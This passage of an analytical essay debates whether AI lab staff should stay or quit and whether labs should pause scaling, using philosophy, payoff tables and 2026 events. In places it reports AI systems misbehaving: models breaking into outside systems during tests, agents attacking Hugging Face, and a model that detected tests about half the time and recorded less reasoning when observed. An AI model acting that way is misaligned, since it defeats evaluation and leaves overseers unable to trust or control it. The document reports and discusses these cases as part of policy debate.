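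She can hardly claim ignorance either, now that senior colleagues have published their fears. In *Good people refuse to do bad things*, Antonin (2026) compares Coxon with the employee who looked at Facebook's internal research five years earlier and found that Instagram was harming teenage girls. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Facebook had measured a harm that was already happening, while Coxon had only forecasts. But someone can be reckless without knowing that the harm will come, if she takes the risk seriously and goes ahead anyway.

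An alignment researcher knows at least as much about the danger, although she doesn't share the aim of scaling regardless of risk, and her work may make the model safer. But her research may also help the lab to scale, as Paul Christiano's did at OpenAI, and her presence may lead outsiders to trust the lab more than they should. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, wrote his long explanation of why he joined partly to limit that effect on trust. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important part in that.

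He believes Anthropic does more good than harm overall, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks a safety researcher can be right to work for a company that does more harm than good, as long as her own work helps. Lepora and Goodin's aid workers could have made the same argument. It is a good defence if her research mainly reduces the risk, but a weak one if it mostly makes the next product saleable.

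The product engineer who builds a lab's billing system contributes least to the danger. She is easy to replace and may never have thought about superintelligence. Still, customers' money pays for training runs, so Glover would hold her responsible for a small share of the harm. Kutz would count her as a participant if she sees her job as part of the lab's larger project.

Scott Alexander has extended this reasoning to people who merely use frontier models. Zvi Mowshowitz was appalled by the comparison, and Lepora and Goodin's criteria help explain why. A subscriber pays for a tiny part of the work and does none of it, so treating her like a pretraining researcher ignores most of what determines blame.

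### Wrong, but perhaps the thing to do

Mowshowitz thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, unless they have an exceptionally good reason to continue. Although he isn't a deontologist (someone who believes certain acts are wrong whatever good comes of them), he says that the work is evil by deontological standards, and that people who decide to do it anyway should not pretend otherwise.

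His rule is presumably something like "nobody may impose a grave risk on other people without their consent." That rule can't cover every risk, because anyone who drives a car puts pedestrians in some danger. Most people accept this because the risk to each of them is small, they benefit from cars themselves, and elected governments make the traffic laws. A 10% chance of killing everybody is not small, and no electorate has approved it.

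According to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a democratic process for a technology this important would begin by deciding whether to build it at all. Anthropic and a non-profit brought together about 1,000 Americans to help update Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, but nobody asked them whether Claude should exist. Carlsmith, who went to work on the constitution, agrees that no private company should be able to impose this risk on every living human.

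Consent is harder to insist on when somebody else is already imposing the danger. If a bus driver fainted and a passenger grabbed the wheel without asking the others, few of them would complain as long as she steered well. Lab employees often see themselves as that passenger, but unlike them, she didn't help to start the bus. Everyone aboard can also see that the bus is out of control, while the public can't check a lab's claim that its rivals will cause a disaster first.

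In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), Michael Walzer argued that a politician who orders the torture of a captive to find hidden bombs might be right to give the order and still be guilty of a moral crime. This is similar to calling an act wrong and then allowing it, which may seem pointless. Many philosophers find Walzer's view incoherent because they think a person can't be guilty of doing what she ought to do.

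Whether a researcher considers her job wrong but necessary or simply justified has practical consequences, though. If she thinks it is wrong but necessary, she has to keep checking that it is still necessary and be candid about what she is doing. She also has reason to feel uneasy about growing rich from it. If she thinks it is justified, she can stop worrying once she has made up her mind. Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint about "moral debt" was essentially that labs take on the work as wrong but necessary, then behave as if it were simply justified.

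### Lesser evils and second militias

Alexander wrote *Against SURA* in the autumn of 2026 to oppose the view that careful labs must stop alone and worried employees must quit. (Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complains that he attacks a weak version of it.) Alexander would most like to see a pause that includes governments, and failing that, one among the labs that take the danger seriously. But if both attempts fail, he doesn't think good people have to abandon the least bad lab. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes the four comparisons Alexander offered in defence of this position:

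- He supports the Democrats despite thinking that both main American parties lie constantly.
- He hates war, but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.
- He wants every country to give up nuclear weapons, but not one country while its enemies keep theirs.
- He thinks Twitter is terrible, but stays so that bad people don't dominate it.

Alexander admits that none of these analogies is perfect. They share a flaw, because in each one the lesser evil doesn't threaten to cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Ukrainian shells endanger the invader, while a lab's model would endanger everyone, including the people the lab hopes to protect. Nuclear weapons are a closer match, but they can deter an enemy without being launched. A lab has to train and run its model to gain anything, and those steps might kill everyone.

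Ben Pace answers with cases in which both sides create the same danger. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, so a second militia arms to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In another, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction because a rival is doing so. In a third, a company launches a lethally addictive social network to draw users away from another, and promises to make it safe later. In the last, an employee's company gives up safety work to build a doomsday device, arguing that its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's and "slightly smarter about safety".

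Pace's comparisons capture the danger better but fit Alexander's problem less well. He asks what the Mexican government should do with the second militia once the cartels have been defeated. That question is easy to answer, but nobody has defeated the other AI labs. If the cartels were a week from taking the capital and the government had no army, many people would want the second militia to fight. The doomsday company is a better test of a personal decision, but Pace assumes the company is only slightly safer, and Alexander thinks the differences between labs matter a great deal.

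A careful lab can reduce or increase the danger, depending on whether the race ends when it finishes first. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless lab working alone has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 10% chance. If the careful lab finishes first and this ends the race, its staff have cut the danger from 25% to 10%. If both labs finish and their risks are independent, the danger rises from 25% to 1 − (0.90 × 0.75) = 32.5%. The comparison with Ukraine fits the first situation, and the comparison with the social network fits the second. A researcher can't learn from analogies which situation she is in.

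Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has an objection that doesn't depend on such numbers. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) he recalls an older essay in which Alexander praised "asymmetric" weapons, such as logical debate, that work better for people who are right. Racing, he argues, gives them no such advantage. Buterin's rule is to treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same, and he thinks a plan built on "we are the good guys" breaks it. He claims only medium confidence in these views. Alexander replied that he also favours asymmetric weapons and fair bargains, but that when bargaining fails, the better side has no duty to surrender.

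Buterin has the stronger point about how people should reason. Sharma and Monalisa observe in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that each company can regard itself as responsible while the race remains irresponsible. But some labs may really be safer than others, and a researcher with good evidence of this shouldn't have to ignore it just because less honest people would claim the same.

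### If the danger is small or the benefits are large

Many people in AI see nothing to excuse, because they don't believe the work could kill everyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be turned up. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can only learn about the world by observing and experimenting. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that later models will at some point pass humans. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence can't be compared, but it doesn't settle how much the need for slow experiments would limit a machine cleverer than people.

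The technologist Ramez Naam thinks concentrated power is the greatest danger. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he favors many competing labs and open models that people can use to check one another. On this view, an employee who helps a second or third lab keep up may be doing something good, even though she makes the race more crowded. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a model alone could pose a material risk of extinction.

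A researcher can also accept that superintelligence would be dangerous but think that this year's work is safe, and plan to leave before that changes. Her plan requires her to recognise when to leave, and that moment may be close. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* quotes Paul Christiano's warning in November 2026 of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thinks people had revised their forecasts too far and too quickly.

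The argument from benefits accepts the danger and weighs it against the cost of waiting. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

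This counts only people alive now, and anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a delay for an even smaller reduction in risk. Benefits can therefore justify haste only if waiting barely lowers the risk. That could be true, for example, if rivals used the year to catch up and nobody learned anything useful about safety. Carlsmith does not think the benefits currently justify anyone in developing superintelligence. He thinks the only viable justification is that somebody else may develop it anyway, which leads back to Glover.

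People who value different outcomes will accept different risks. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Better forecasts would do little to settle a disagreement with someone who held that view.

### What would change their minds

Alexander's defence of working at the least bad lab depends mostly on factual claims. If careful labs turned out to be adding to the danger, his own reasoning would give their staff no grounds to stay. Naam admits that his view also depends on a factual claim. So does an employee's argument that others would take her place, which recruiters can help to check because they have a fair idea of how long it takes to fill her job.

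Kutz's principle doesn't depend on such facts. Even if a pretraining researcher proved that her lab could replace her tomorrow, Kutz would still hold her accountable for what she helped to build. Buterin would also still object after good news about a particular lab, because he dislikes a rule that every side can use to excuse itself. Williams would consider how much harm George's refusal would do, but he would not decide the matter on that alone.

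Mowshowitz and Alexander disagree less than their language suggests. Mowshowitz allows that a good enough reason could justify the work, and Alexander would prefer that nobody had to do it. They could agree on every probability and both tell the same alignment researcher to keep her job, but Mowshowitz would still want her to describe the job as taking part in something wrong and to prove that she had to do it.

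A researcher who stays because "someone else will" can test whether that is her real reason by asking what evidence would make her leave. She might leave if she learned that her team couldn't replace her for a year, or that her lab was speeding up its rivals. If she can't think of any such evidence, she is staying for some other reason.

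## Should a lab stop scaling if its rivals will not?

Anyone inside a lab who opposes its scaling eventually has to say what its executives should do instead, and the simplest answer is to stop training more powerful models. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could go on using ChatGPT or Claude as they do now, so a lab that paused would still have something to sell. But it might fall behind its rivals, and executives can reasonably ask what they would get in return.

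### Kinds of pause

In a unilateral pause, one lab halts capabilities work without any promise from its rivals to do the same. In a conditional pause, the lab halts, or stays halted, only if named rivals halt too. A time-limited pause ends on a set date unless the lab extends it. A lab could combine these, for example by pausing alone for three months and then extending the pause only if others had joined.

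StopTheRace.ai, which called a protest outside the labs' offices for March 2026, wanted each company to promise to stop if every other AI company in the world did. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like this, while Anthropic had expressed interest but made no commitment. Such a promise commits a lab to almost nothing, because it doesn't apply if any other company refuses to stop. Scott Alexander thought the request was reasonable but very unlikely to succeed.

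People often argue about one kind of pause when somebody has proposed another. Alexander parodied this in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten), where a supporter keeps proposing a verified deal between America and China and an opponent keeps replying that America can't stop alone.

### Two labs and their incentives

Suppose labs A and B each choose whether to pause or race, and each lab scores the possible outcomes by how much it would like them. The scores are invented.

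| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 6, B 6 | A 0, B 8 |
| **A races** | A 8, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 6 by pausing and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 6. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, each lab prefers both pausing to both racing, but would most like to race alone.

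Now suppose both labs come to believe that a lone winner would probably lose control of its own AI, so they lower the score for racing alone from 8 to 4. A joint halt is now the best outcome for each. A should pause if it expects B to pause, and race if it expects B to race. If *p* is the chance that B pauses, A expects 6*p* from pausing and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. Both labs could want to stop and still race because neither trusted the other to pause.

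Employees can lower the 8 by persuading their executives that winning alone would be disastrous. They may also raise *p* if they learn from friends at the other lab that its staff want to stop too.

### What verification adds

Inspections would reassure a lab that its rival had stopped, and would make cheating less attractive to a lab that still wanted to race alone. Suppose both labs have agreed to pause, and inspectors catch a secret training run with probability *c*. If they catch one, the other lab resumes and both are racing again. A lab that cheats can expect 2*c* + 8(1 − *c*), compared with 6 for keeping the agreement, so cheating is worse than keeping the agreement once *c* is above one third. This assumes that inspectors catch the run before it has produced much. If a few weeks of secret training could decide the race, a good chance of catching it later would not deter cheating.

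Anthropic made the same point in a June 2026 report, *When AI Builds Itself*, which said "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" and that training is far easier to hide than missile silos. Hahn, in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, complained that the report said a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but specified none of them. Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, thought the company wanted credit for discussing an option it would probably never use.

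The most detailed proposals for verification rely on regulating chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a scheme in which chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres that train models would have to publish the size of their training runs and be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the American or the Chinese government halt the work. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* covers a proposal from more than two dozen researchers for a pause of about ten years, during which factories would make only chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones.

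A lab can lobby for these schemes but can't set them up by itself. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI published its base models' perplexity over time as a possible, more modest way to track and pace progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Labs could easily share these scores, but each would be reporting its own, and the scores wouldn't reflect abilities that models gain from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

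### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander's essay *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") set off a fierce argument in the autumn about stopping alone. Under the definition of SURA that Mowshowitz quotes, labs and countries have a duty to stop, and capabilities and alignment researchers have a duty to quit. Alexander objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues.

He supports Plan A, which means working for a global pause, but he doesn't expect it to happen. His fallback, Plan C, covers everything else that might go well. Vitalik Buterin, who opposes it, summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA* as four steps:

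1. Companies that take alignment seriously race, and widen their lead over the others as much as possible.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

The alignment work in the third step would probably consist of ordinary stopgaps, good enough to keep the models under control until they could do most of the research themselves. It requires a lead and people at the leading companies who care about alignment. If those companies stop now and those people resign, someone less careful reaches the dangerous point first, with no time left for this work. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) gives an economist's version of the argument. Safety measures take time and money, which only companies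 with a lead and some market power can spare. If the leaders paused, the followers would catch up and everyone would have to take more risks. But Decker is much less worried than Alexander, and sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years.

Mowshowitz accepts that SURA would wreck Plan C if everyone Alexander calls alignment-minded obeyed it. But nobody expects that, and he thinks a few resignations or a moderate pause might help even Plan C. How much they help or hurt depends on who stops and when.

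Plan C also depends on whether a lead of several months would be long enough to solve alignment. Alexander gave a really good version of the plan at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a solution within a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander explained that he puts the overall chance of disaster at 25%, and that a really good Plan C should cut that by a little more than half. He had reached his estimate by adjusting his general level of worry, without estimating how long the research would take.

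A lab that races ahead to gain time for alignment work could lose that time if its model is stolen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that a very powerful model delayed for safety reasons would have a good chance of leaking or being stolen. Christiano wants the labs to pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment are ready.

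If rivals keep a steady pace, a pause by the leading lab alone delays the frontier by the length of the pause or of the lab's lead, whichever is shorter. A lab that is four months ahead and pauses for three is still in front when it resumes, and the world's most capable model arrives three months later than it would have. If the lab pauses for a year, a rival passes it after four months, so the frontier is delayed by only four months and the lab loses its lead. A lab can use its lead at any point. Alexander wants to save it for the most dangerous moment, but his critics doubt that the labs will recognise that moment.

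The leading lab may have only a small lead. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest model in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and was slightly behind on another. If unreleased models are as close, both sides have a problem, because a lone pause by either company would do little to delay the frontier and Plan C would have little time for its third step.

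### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, defends a less drastic kind of unilateral pause, in which a lab announces that it has stopped frontier training runs and perhaps small-scale capabilities research too. The lab defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with other companies. It offers to adapt the definition later so that others can join. Meanwhile, its staff move to alignment and product work. If no other company joins, the lab resumes training.

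The option to resume limits how much harm a failed pause can do. Suppose the chance of disaster is 25% if everyone races and 10% if all the labs halt, and that a careful lab which stops for good while the others continue raises it to 28%. If *f* is the chance that its pause brings in the others, the pause reduces the expected risk when

15*f* > 3(1 − *f*),

which means *f* has to be above about 17%. If the lab resumes after three months and a failed attempt adds only one percentage point of risk, *f* needs to be above only about 6%. With these invented figures, a person who thought there was a one in ten chance of being followed would reject the permanent pause and accept the short one.

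Irving argues that a conditional pause is no easier to ask of executives, even though they don't have to go first. A company that has promised to stop if its rivals stop must later decide whether they have, using ambiguous evidence and guesses about how everyone will react, and companies don't tend to act on that basis. This is a good point, but his own plan has a similar difficulty, because the lab has to judge whether anyone has followed before it decides to resume. A fixed end date would make that decision easier, but rivals would then know exactly how long to wait. An early pause that fails could also make investors and staff less willing to support another when the danger is greater.

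Some people worry that a pause would never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a general pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long collapse in funding. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk of that lasting, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology this valuable. Grace seems right about the field as a whole, but a single lab that paused alone would face more risk, since its investors could move their money to a competitor and never come back.

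### Is Plan C just racing?

Buterin would object to Plan C even if the lead were long enough. He compares Alexander's essay with a domineering, nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur, and says that in practice the two plans "amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to get powerful AI before people they trust less do. He thinks AI circles around San Francisco have moved from building large coalitions to relying on small ones, and that this explains both the entrepreneur's crude version and Alexander's thoughtful one.

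Alexander replied that he would rather have a joint pause than a race. In the part of the reply that Pace quotes, he also accepted that the most safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause. That is a serious concession, because Plan C without its second step is a race. Still, Buterin goes too far in treating the plans as identical, because a company that stops near the end to work on safety behaves differently from one that doesn't. But outsiders can't tell beforehand which kind a company is unless it has bound itself to stop.

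### What the labs promised

Anthropic's scaling policy contained such a promise until its third version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This has some logic, since a lab with no lead can do little to delay the frontier by stopping alone. But Anthropic would be judging its own lead, and the exception applies when the race is closest and labs are under the most pressure to cut corners.

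OpenAI's framework has had a related exception since 2025. Rodriguez notes that the company may relax its own safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. If every lab adopted that exception, the least careful lab could lower the standard for all of them.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped some work in 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe that summer's pauses. The Associated Press reported OpenAI's wider pause in September, and Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, mentions Anthropic's later delay.

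| Lab | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | External hacking evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
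| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, autumn | Pretraining of its next model | Six weeks |

None of these pauses depended on what a rival did. They were also narrower than the halt that some people wanted, and most lasted only weeks. Rodriguez calls OpenAI's summer decision expensive and admirable, but adds that the company then released Astra although its outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Around half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. Hahn's criticism of Anthropic's June report also applies here, because the pause gave OpenAI time to run more tests but did not require it to wait for a satisfactory answer.

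### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, drew objections as well as support. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* raises the questions of who would choose the outside evaluators he proposed and whether companies should run the body that sets common standards. It also suggests that he hoped to head off stricter regulation, and warns that American antitrust law might impede an agreement between rivals to hold back.

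In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to develop the next one. If a lab would otherwise produce a new generation every 120 days, a 90-day wait could stretch that to 210 days, cutting the pace from about three generations a year to fewer than two. The effect would be smaller if the lab kept working with its older models during the wait.

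Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, but the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately would make that power hard to use. According to Wiblin, the government would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and each order to stop would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't.

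Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. His answer would show whether he would prefer a joint halt to winning, leaving aside any doubt that one is possible. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would know.

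On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. By then, no new law had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

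### Did any rival follow?

No lab is publicly known to have stopped training because another had. OpenAI and Anthropic paused at similar times in the summer, but each was also dealing with incidents involving its own models. By 19 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models.

Rivals have copied less demanding commitments. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators, although Mowshowitz says neither company has yet given them the full employee-like access it promised. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for one lab to change another, but the account is Amodei's own, and a lab gives up far less by adopting a popular safety practice than by forgoing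 a training run.

There is better evidence that followers depend on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They learn from American models' outputs, copy methods that American labs have shown to work, and sometimes benefit from leaks. If American labs held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

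These estimates weaken the argument that China would inevitably overtake the United States if it slowed down. They are less relevant to a pause by Anthropic or OpenAI alone, because the two companies are roughly level and the other already has the chips and staff to continue.

To tell whether a unilateral pause slows the field or only changes its leader, outsiders would need to know when rivals started their large training runs and how much computing power they used, before and after the pause. Release dates are a poor substitute because labs can hold back finished models, which could easily hide a six-week delay. If rivals kept to their schedules and overtook the lab that paused, only the leader would have changed. If their runs fell behind plans made before the pause, the pause might have slowed them, but so could a shared shock such as the Hugging Face attack.

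The effect of a pause would also depend on what the lab did with its chips. Rivals couldn't rent them while the lab was using them to serve customers, but if the lab gave them up, it might speed up the companies it had hoped to slow. Customers and staff could also move to a rival.

A lab could test whether its rivals would stop by announcing a three-month halt, inviting one named rival to join, and asking that rival to let the same evaluators record both companies' training. A rival that wanted to race would probably refuse, but its refusal would be public, and its employees could ask why.

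## Does a concerned researcher do more good by staying or by leaving?

Employees can't order their lab to pause, but they can decide whether to keep working there. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger publicly agreed about the danger of superintelligence, but Coxon had just left Anthropic and Hubinger was staying. That same week Joe Benton announced that he had left Anthropic's safety team and would join the evaluation group METR, because he wanted to inform the public about the risks from outside (Rai, 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*). All three may have chosen well, since they had different jobs and different things to offer elsewhere.

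### What ten people could do in a careless lab

The best-known argument for staying assumes the lab is a bad one. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) of Redwood Research describes a company that is rushing and occasionally talks about AI risk, but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its models might scheme against it. Ten of its employees do, but they have so little standing that they can keep their jobs only by being easier to tolerate than to fire. Any safeguard they introduce must need few resources and not slow anyone else down, or their colleagues will remove it.

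Shlegeris imagines giving the ten about 3% of the company's computing power. They could use it to collect evidence of danger that might persuade their colleagues, to make it harder for a model to escape, and to do alignment research on a model that people could eventually trust with more of the work. Far more worried researchers would be working outside the company than inside it, and they could design safety techniques that ten busy people could install. This is the best part of the argument, because those techniques only help a lab if someone there is willing to use them.

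Some readers who knew large AI companies thought he was too optimistic. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work. The exception he gave was checking afterwards what the company's own models had done, using records of their activity, which would inconvenience few people. He expected the ten to get about 0.3% of the computing power, though he thought even that was enough for useful work. Another reader pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, a promise OpenAI seems not to have kept.

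Staying also puts a researcher in a position to act when it matters most. If a lab's models start doing most of its research, someone who has already left can't read their logs or tell the board what she found. But one commenter warned that a lab with automated research might need only a small, trusted group and could keep the project secret from everyone else. A researcher known to be worried is unlikely to be included, so she might stay for years to be present at the critical moment and find out about it only after it becomes public.

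### Who leaves first, and who stays too long

Hirschman (1970) began *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* by asking why the Nigerian railways did not improve as they lost customers to lorries. He concluded that the customers who minded the poor service most, and would have complained loudest, were the ones who had switched. Public money covered the losses, so managers could carry on as before. A lab with rich investors and many applicants is in a similar position. When nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff left, those who remained had fewer allies in the next dispute.

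Hirschman later found an exception to his theory, which had led him to expect that emigration would weaken protest. In a 1993 essay on the fall of East Germany, he described how people escaping through Hungary in 1989 had encouraged others to protest at home. Something similar happened on a small scale after Coxon left Anthropic. "Jacob took the group chat public," one employee wrote to colleagues, in a message quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Six people told the newspaper that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development. They could do so only because they had stayed in their jobs, so a public departure probably does most good when it leaves many sympathetic colleagues behind.

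Hirschman was just as interested in people who stay too long. His main example came from *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) by James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy in the State Department and the White House. When George Ball, the under-secretary of state, opposed sending more troops to Vietnam, his colleagues treated him as the official devil's advocate. They regularly asked for his objections, listened politely and went on escalating. This let Ball feel that he had spoken up and his colleagues feel that they had considered the alternative. The number of American troops in Vietnam rose from about 23,000 at the start of 1965 to more than 300,000 when Ball left the government in September 1966.

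Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap", in which an official gives way on today's issue to keep his influence for tomorrow's. Hirschman added that predictable objections are easy to discount, and that a dissenter who agrees to be a loyal member of the team gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest. An alignment team that regularly warns of extinction but never stops anything could end up in Ball's position.

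If an organisation can harm everybody, including the people who leave it, then the more dangerous it becomes, the more its critics feel that they must stay to prevent the worst. Hirschman noticed that this reasoning also gives careerists a public-spirited excuse for staying, but he didn't think it was always wrong. Where governments could destroy the world, he wrote, it might be useful if some enlightened officials had "a measure of spinelessness", so that they would still be inside when the crisis came. But this would help only if they found their courage at that point.

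In March 1968 Clark Clifford, President Johnson's new defence secretary, helped to persuade him to stop escalating the Vietnam War. Johnson had thought of Clifford as a supporter of the war, so his doubts carried weight that George Ball's repeated objections had lost. A researcher who wants to be heard at the critical moment might therefore do better to choose her objections carefully than to object to everything. But she might keep saving her influence and never use it.

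### Bengio's letter

Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of modern deep learning, asked lab employees on 8 October to stop waiting, and argued that anyone who truly prioritised safety should leave. He addressed his letter, published by Transformer, to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He said he was not judging those who stayed, and accepted that they had far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model, and he did not expect regulation to arrive in time.

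Bengio also offered them somewhere to go, so he was recruiting as well as advising. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. That sum is very small compared with a frontier lab's budget, and a researcher who needs to study the most capable models would lose access to them at LawZero. Other researchers need that access less. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by a researcher shortly before joining a frontier lab's safety team, points out that most promising approaches to AI safety began outside the labs, which adopted them later. This supports Bengio's view that good work can happen elsewhere, but it also supports Shlegeris, because somebody at the lab has to adopt that work.

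Not everyone who leaves agrees with Bengio. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that working there was still one of the most useful things most people could do, especially in safety or security. That was before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and he may think differently now. His advice was consistent with his own departure, because a policy researcher who wants to criticise the whole industry gains more from independence than a security engineer does.

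A common objection to advice like Bengio's is that only worried researchers would follow it. One critic guessed, purely for illustration, that their departure might slow AI by 1% while making the field 10% less aware of the danger. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, thinks their departure would change almost nothing at the labs, because safety staff there have so little effect now. She goes too far, because OpenAI could hardly have scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns unless somebody inside had reported the bad test results. It is harder to say whether a replacement would have reported them too.

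### Sounding the alarm from inside

Some researchers stay mainly so they can warn the world if they see disaster coming. Joe Rogero, who tells software engineers never to take a job at a frontier lab, is sympathetic to this plan but has three doubts about it.

He expects labs to keep their most sensitive information for senior people, and to restrict it further as the stakes rise. A new recruit is unlikely to learn more than the worried senior staff already know, and some of them say privately that they would blow the whistle. This is a good reason not to join a lab to keep watch, but a weaker reason for a senior researcher to leave. Warning signs can also appear well below senior level, as the agents' message board did at OpenAI.

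Rogero also thinks that a whistleblower gets only one chance. Even if the lab can't legally fire her, it can move her away from sensitive work, so she has an incentive to wait for better evidence until it is too late. He is right about disclosures to outsiders, but inside the lab she can raise the alarm more than once. Ball's experience suggests, however, that each warning may count for less than the last.

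His last doubt is that the evidence may never be clear enough. There may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious, and evidence that terrifies a researcher may look like an odd log file to a senator. This is probably the most serious problem with the plan. It also weakens the case for leaving, because someone who resigns now has even less evidence to show. The plan is most realistic for a researcher who can say in advance what evidence she expects to see, which people would understand it, and how she could lawfully get it to them.

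### What a job does to judgement

A researcher who plans to speak up later is relying on her future self to see things as she does now. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) argues that she shouldn't, because the company's money and prestige will change her. Elmore adds that one person who joins a company of a thousand will not change it. People outside the labs also keep quiet, some because they hope to be hired one day and others because they don't want to offend their friends.

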